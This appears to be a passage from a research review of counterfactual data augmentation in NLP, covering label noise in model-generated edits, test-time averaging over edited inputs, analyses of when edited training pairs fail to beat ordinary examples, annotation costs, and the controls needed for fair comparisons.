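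In a hand-checked sample, about 40% of CORE's labels were wrong. Its examples still beat human-written ones on all three out-of-domain sentiment tests, so clean labels can't be essential there. This only slightly weakens the argument that cleaner labels explain CATFOOD's gains, because CORE's examples were a small addition to a large, clean training set, whereas CATFOOD's made up at least a third of the total. A failed sentiment edit may also leave a mixed review that partly fits its new label, whereas a wrong name given as the answer to a question doesn't fit even partly.

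### Choosing a model to judge the edits

An error rate of 40% makes an automatic check attractive, but it requires choosing a model to do the checking. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write counterfactuals for news classification, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Fifteen models then judged whether each edit had changed the label. For comparison, 90 people labelled 45 edits from each combination of generator and dataset.

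For each kind of judge, Wang and colleagues counted how often its rate of changed labels was closest to the human rate and divided that by how often it was furthest away. Models unrelated to the generator and not fine-tuned on the task did best, with a ratio of 2.17. Unrelated models that had been fine-tuned did worst, with 0.54, even though they were generally the most accurate on the original data. This is probably because a model trained on ordinary examples relies on patterns that edited examples break.

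The checks in both question answering pipelines look weak because they are not fully independent of the models that write the questions. Retrieve-Generate-Filter checks its questions with six models fine-tuned on Natural Questions, the same data used to train its question generator. In CATFOOD, Flan-UL2 checks the questions it generates as well as those from LLaMA and GPT-NeoxT, so the check is independent only for the latter two.

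Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, so Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic augmentation still needs human oversight. The human labels may account for part of the gap. Participants decided that all the sampled inference edits had changed the label, which is suspicious, and their overall agreement with each other was moderate. One generator had inserted phrases such as "stock market" into a baseball report to turn it into business news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such words could mislead people without background knowledge.

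The study also compares overall rates, so a judge could match the human rate while mislabeling many individual edits, and training depends on the individual labels. In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 originals and their edits. The correlation between a judge's agreement with people and the usefulness of its labels was moderate for news (0.41) and weak for the other two tasks. None of the tasks was question answering, where a judge would have to verify a particular answer as well as notice a change.

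### Newer generators

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used language models to write counterfactuals for related purposes. *SALAD* (2025) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) made edits for natural language inference. SALAD, like CORE, avoids the neutral label, which is hard to distinguish from entailment and contradiction.

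Training on counterfactuals written by a language model does not always make a model more robust. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on machine-written counterfactuals in several languages and tested them on human-labelled ones. Robustness generally improved on SIB200, a topic classification dataset, but fell on the English part of XNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

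*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next one. For this test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote variations of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) starts from altered facts spread across a table, a passage and a graph of related entities. Three models each write a question about these facts, and the program picks one at random. This is a simple way to keep one model's usual phrasing from dominating a dataset.

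Kehelella and Dutta say that training language models on counterfactuals has received limited attention, and cite CATFOOD and a study of summarisation as examples of existing work. Their own method uses a newer generator, but only to rewrite passages. CATFOOD's comparison of generators is therefore still useful, but its noise rates and gains come from using 2022 and 2023 models to improve a much smaller one.

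### Averaging over edits at test time

Edits can also reduce reliance on a shortcut without training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, October 2026) proposes editing each input when the model receives it and averaging the model's predictions. Unlike counterfactual questions, these edits change only the shortcut, so the right answer should stay the same.

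If s is a possible value of the shortcut and τ(x, s) is the input x edited to have that value, the averaged prediction is

f(x) = Σ w_s(x) · M(τ(x, s))

M is the model's predicted probability of a "yes", and the weights w_s add up to 1. One of the two tasks was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The shortcut was a closing sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect or is unsure. Some invented numbers show how averaging helps:

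| Solution | User says correct | User is unsure | User says incorrect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If the user doubts the right solution and endorses the wrong one, the model scores the right one 0.30 and the wrong one 0.80, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The averages rank the solutions correctly whatever the user said.

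Equal weights are enough to get the order right if the shortcut adds a fixed amount to the model's log-odds, regardless of the rest of the text. The probabilities may still be too high or too low. To correct them, Matton and colleagues also tried weighting each edited text by how probable the model considers it. Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses these weights only if three checks on unlabelled data all pass. Otherwise it uses equal weights.

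The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In the hardest test, the shortcut predicted the correct label during fine-tuning but the opposite label afterwards. The table gives AUROC (also called AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Models | Task | Ordinary prediction | Select-CTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on inputs and labels | Grading mathematics | 0.062 | 0.725 |
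| Fine-tuned on inputs and labels | Attorney or paralegal | 0.271 | 0.930 |
| Not fine-tuned | Grading mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 |
| Not fine-tuned | Attorney or paralegal | 0.762 | 0.792 |

The second task is to tell from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. The largest gains came where Matton and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves. For models without fine-tuning, the method removed most of the influence of the user's opinion, but the models were still not good at grading the solutions.

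Both tasks have only two possible labels, so neither is question answering. The method also requires someone to name the shortcut and list its values in advance. This is easy when the shortcut is a sentence of opinion, but harder when it is a habit such as choosing a name near words from the question. With free-text answers, a program would also have to determine which differently worded answers count as the same before combining their probabilities.

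## When counterfactual pairs do no better than ordinary examples

Generated questions also give a model more training data, so its gains may come mostly from the extra data rather than from pairing each original question with an altered version. Researchers have tested this most directly with examples that people edited by hand, where wrong labels are less of a problem. Several of these experiments found no advantage over the same number of ordinary examples. They used small fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and many studied natural language inference.

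### Equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, reused the inference examples that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's crowdworkers had edited. The originals came from SNLI, a large inference dataset built from descriptions of scenes. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three sets:

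- 1,700 original examples
- the same originals plus their edited versions, 8,300 examples in all
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples

They then tested the models on MNLI, an out-of-domain inference dataset with text from ten sources. Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary examples. Without this last comparison, counterfactual augmentation would have looked like a success.

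Counterfactual pairs may do no better than ordinary examples because an edited example repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size and 21,500 in the originals alone. The edits added some new language, but less than new examples would have.

Models trained on the edited and ordinary sets also performed similarly on most challenge sets. The exception was a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it contains "not", a word that often appears in contradictions. On this test, the model trained on the edited set did worse than even the one trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the extra examples had made the model less robust.

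Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a likely cause in the same data. Pairs whose second sentence contained a negation word were usually contradictions, and this was even more common after editing. Adding "not" is an easy way to make a true statement false, so the editing strengthened this shortcut while removing some others. Accuracy was lower after training on the edited set than after training on ordinary examples, at 49.6% versus 57.5% on the test with the added phrase and 55.7% versus 63.3% on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions.

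### Why an unedited feature loses its weight

An earlier paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), used a linear model to explain why editing should help. The model has two features, a valid one that determines the label and a shortcut. If the model receives only an imperfect measurement of the valid feature, it also gives weight to the shortcut. Editing the valid feature removes the correlation between the shortcut and the label, so the model stops giving weight to the shortcut.

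Real text has many valid features, and a minimal edit usually changes only one of them. Joshi and He give the example of a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain the number "two" but have different labels, so within the pair the number carries no information about the label. A model trained only on such pairs learns to check the verb and may miss the error in "The three children near the lady are eating something."

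A small example with invented numbers shows the effect on a linear model. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two valid features, A and B, and a shortcut S. In the original data, each averages +1 when the label is +1 and −1 when it is −1, with independent random noise of variance 1. The least-squares weights w satisfy

Cov(x, x) · w = Cov(x, y)

where x is the list of features. In the original data, each feature has a variance of 2, a covariance of 1 with each other feature and a covariance of 1 with the label. By symmetry the weights are equal, so 2w + w + w = 1 and each weight is 0.25.

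Now an editor flips the label of every example by changing only A. In the edited copies, B keeps its old value while the label is reversed, so the covariance between B and the label is −1. Averaging this with the +1 from the originals gives 0. The same happens to S. The least-squares solution has a weight of 0.5 on A and 0 on B and S, so editing has removed the valid feature B along with the shortcut S.

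The table also includes a case where edits of A make up only a tenth of the training data and a case where the editor always changes both A and B. The last three columns give accuracy when the shortcut works as it did in training, when it is unrelated to the label, and when it points to the wrong label.

| Training data | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on S | Shortcut works | Shortcut unrelated | Shortcut reversed |
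|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Edits of A, a tenth of the data | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 94.7% | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| Edits of A, half of the data | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits of A and B, half of the data | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

Editing only A in every example helps if the shortcut is reversed at test time but hurts if the shortcut is just uninformative. This may be why models trained on edited data can do well on challenge sets, which often reverse a shortcut, without improving on new domains. Editing a small proportion of the examples helps in both cases because the model can still learn from the ordinary examples that B matters.

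Joshi and He prove a related result for squared error. They assume that the valid features together carry as much signal as the shortcut. Let a be the share of the valid signal that the editor changes. According to their proof, edited data does worse than the original if a is below about 0.767. However, their algebra omits the covariance between the edited and unedited valid features, which exists because both follow the label. With that term included, the error is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) after editing and 1/6 with the original data, so incomplete edits can still do harm, as they conclude, but only if a is below 0.5.

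Neural networks are not linear, and classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that cross-entropy has the same tendency, because the quickest way to separate two versions of an example is to put more weight on whatever differs between them. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls this myopia and analyses it with another linear method.

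### What models learned from each type of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted human edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, and adding or removing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 SNLI originals and 700 edits, and compared each model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertion pairs from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. The negation test had only 80 examples, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

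The results were better on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions. Training on one type of edit raised accuracy on other types in ten of twelve comparisons. In the other two, training on negations lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Paranjape and colleagues also saw gains transfer between types of generated question.

The proportion of edits may explain the difference as much as the task does. Half of the inference examples were edits, but only 683 of the 9,427 examples in the BoolQ experiment were. When Joshi and He repeated the inference experiment with 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edits, accuracy on other types never fell by more than 1.5 points. This agrees with the small linear example, where B kept most of its weight after a few edits of A.

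Joshi and He also trained on all types of edit together and varied the amount of data. On MNLI, edited SNLI data beat an equal amount of ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. They tested the BoolQ models out of domain on yes/no questions from MultiRC, which require combining several sentences. Edited and ordinary data gave similar F1 at about 1,000 examples, but adding more edited data lowered the score. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the few types of edit in the data.

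If so, new kinds of edit should help more than additional edits of the same kind. Accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 inference examples. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Training on the full edited set raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

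### A later replication

Qiu and colleagues returned to the same human-edited data in 2024, using as many ordinary examples as edited ones and averaging over seven runs for inference. They also tested a contrastive objective:

L = λ · L_CL + (1 − λ) · L_CE

L_CE is cross-entropy, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_CL pulls together the vectors of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. An example's vector must therefore differ from that of its edited version and from those of unrelated examples in the batch with different labels. The edited words alone can't distinguish it from the unrelated examples, so training pushes the model to use the rest of the text.

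The table gives average accuracy on five out-of-domain inference tests. For the ordinary data, the contrastive method also used paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. SBERT is a smaller model designed to compare sentences.

| Model | Ordinary data | Ordinary data, contrastive | Edited data | Edited data, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.41 | 52.44 | 52.69 | 55.59 |
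| RoBERTa | 64.65 | 65.93 | 63.82 | 66.78 |
| SBERT | 50.90 | 51.64 | 51.57 | 53.27 |

With cross-entropy alone, the edited data did about as well as the ordinary data, as Huang and colleagues had found. It again did worse on the test with the added negation phrase, by 5.5 to 10 points, but did slightly better on sentiment analysis, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The contrastive objective made the edited data more useful, but part of the gain did not depend on counterfactuals. For RoBERTa, ordinary data with a contrastive objective came within 0.85 points of the best result, while nearly all of BERT's gain required the edited data.

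Qiu and colleagues also found that training on 8,300 examples with four edits per original gave a higher average score than training on 20,000 ordinary examples (64.51% versus 61.22%). Most of that difference comes from a test of the word-overlap shortcut, where training on the edited data scored 14 points higher. On the two halves of MNLI, it scored 1.5 and 0.2 points higher.

### When an edit costs less than a new question

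Comparing equal numbers of edited and new examples is right only if an edit costs as much as a new example. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) compared datasets of equal cost. Their crowdworkers changed up to four words of a BoolQ question to reverse its answer, and others checked the results. They produced 17,323 questions from about 4,000 originals.

Let r be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. If each original and its edits form a group of c questions, then a budget b, measured in new questions, buys C groups:

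b = (1 + (c − 1) · r) · C

If edits are full price (r = 1), a budget of 1,500 buys 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions. If edits are a third of the price, each group costs 2 instead of 4, so the same budget buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

When an edited question cost as much as a new one, the size of the groups made no difference to accuracy on two of the three test sets, so edited questions were about as useful as new ones. They were better value when r, the cost of an edited question relative to a new one, was 0.6 or less. Khashabi and colleagues estimated their own ratio at 0.33, and at that ratio they report a benefit of about 10% on BoolQ's expert-written contrast set and 5% on MultiRC.

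That ratio is uncertain because it assumes that a new question costs 60 cents and an edit costs 20 cents. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports paying crowdworkers a base rate of 15 cents for a new question. The whole project, including pilots and some checking, cost about $50,000 for 150,000 questions, or 33 cents each. If a new question costs 33 cents, r is 0.6, and if it costs 15 cents, an edit costs more than a new question. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) reports that, for inference data, five ways of collecting examples, including editing, all took about three to four minutes per prompt.

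Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on all 9,727 questions in their edited training set. BoolQ's ordinary training set is nearly the same size, with 9,427 questions.

| Test | Ordinary BoolQ | Edited set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 |
| MultiRC yes/no questions | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 |

The edited set did better on MultiRC, which seems to conflict with Joshi and He's finding that more edited BoolQ data made MultiRC results worse. But the MultiRC test had only about 260 questions, so each score's margin of error is about 5 points, and Joshi and He measured F1, while this table lists accuracy. The combined set did best on both unfamiliar tests, but it was twice as large, so it's unclear whether the mixture or the quantity helped.

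Another complication is that the workers kept editing each question until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in its answer. Their questions were therefore hard for a model as well as close to an original, and difficulty alone can change what a model learns.

### Harder questions can help on one test and hurt on another

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool a model, with a bonus for each one that did. All groups used the same Wikipedia passages. The crowdworkers wrote new questions rather than counterfactual pairs, but the study shows how much different measures of robustness can disagree.

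The table gives exact match scores for RoBERTa after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. "Fooled BERT" contains only questions that BERT answered wrongly. "Tried to fool BERT" is a random sample of questions by the same workers, whether or not the questions fooled BERT. The AdversarialQA row covers the part of that dataset written to fool BERT.

| Test set | Fooled BERT | Tried to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
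|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Models trained on the adversarial questions did much better than those trained on ordinary questions on AdversarialQA and DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model, but worse on the other four datasets. With BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of twelve out-of-domain datasets. A researcher who tested only on AdversarialQA would have concluded that the adversarial questions made the model more robust.

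Workers who tried to fool BERT wrote more questions that needed numerical reasoning, 18 in a sample of 100 compared with 7 in a sample of 100 ordinary questions, which may explain the gain on DROP. They also wrote fewer questions about people and dates. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions to prevent these shifts.

Keeping only the questions that fooled the model made results worse on every dataset in the table. One plausible reason is that a question with a wrong recorded answer will usually count as having fooled the model, so selecting difficult questions also selects ones with errors.

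### What automation changes

Once a pipeline is running, a machine-written edit costs far less than a human-written question, so r is close to zero. Khashabi and colleagues simulated this case by keeping 1,000 original questions and adding up to three free edits of each, and accuracy rose with each addition. This is a good reason to use generated questions when the set of human-written ones is fixed and there is no money for more.

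However, a language model that generates counterfactual questions can also easily write unrelated questions about random passages, so these are the realistic alternative to counterfactuals. Comparing generated counterfactuals with human-written questions would show whether generation can replace crowdworkers, but not whether a generated question should resemble an existing one.

Automation can also widen the range of edits, which Joshi and He's results suggest is valuable. Retrieval supplies changes an editor might not think of, and Sachdeva and colleagues credit variety for the gains from their model-written questions. Programs can target known shortcuts too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* finds the two-word phrases most strongly associated with a label, then has a language model rewrite the first sentence of each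 pair so that the opposite label applies. Each phrase then appears about equally often with conflicting labels. If one of the phrases is a valid clue, this step will weaken it along with the shortcuts.

A generator makes some kinds of changes more often than others, much like the crowdworkers who added "not". Retrieve-Generate-Filter, for example, rarely produces negations, and generating more questions would not change that. A generator may also change more than it was asked to. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes this problem in training data for models that score answers, where a language model asked to improve one quality of an answer may also change an irrelevant quality correlated with it. The paper proposes adding pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labeling them as ties.

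Automatically generated questions can also come with wrong answers. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared human edits of film reviews with edits by older programs that rewrite text in a different style. BERT trained on the human edits scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews. Current language models write much better edits, but each new question still needs a correct answer, and generating more questions doesn't lower the share of wrong answers.

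### The controls a fair test needs

The simplest control is a comparison set with as many examples as the augmented set, trained for the same number of steps. Huang and colleagues found that edited data beat the smaller set of originals but only matched the larger one, so their result depends on this control. Among the question answering experiments, Retrieve-Generate-Filter had controls of equal size, but CATFOOD did not.

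Matching the two sets' error rates is harder. If 5% of the triples in one set are faulty and 25% in the other, a model trained on the first sees more correct answers, even if the questions in both are equally useful. Researchers could correct both sets by hand or add wrong answers to the cleaner one until the rates match, though the added errors should resemble the real ones. They would also need to check about 1,100 triples from each set to reliably distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 25%, far more than the published checks of Retrieve-Generate-Filter and CATFOOD covered.

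The third control is a set of generated questions that are not paired with anything in the training data. One way to make it is to split the original questions into two halves, X and Y, and generate counterfactuals for both. One model trains on X and the counterfactuals of X, and another trains on X and the counterfactuals of Y. The two training sets then have the same size, generator, noise rate and mix of edits, and differ only in whether they include the original of each generated question. If the models score the same, the pairing adds nothing, and any gain over training on X alone comes from the generated questions.

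The second model would see a wider range of subjects, since X and Y cover different questions. The comparison should include that advantage because pairing reduces variety, as Huang and colleagues showed by counting word sequences. None of the question answering studies described above made this comparison. The random-passage control of Paranjape and colleagues came closest, but it differed in more than the pairing.

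Each model should then be tested separately on the original dataset, other domains and near-identical pairs, since the randomised study found that a gain on one kind of test can come with a loss on another. The near-identical pairs should come from people or a different generator, so that a model doesn't score higher just because the test pairs resemble its training questions.
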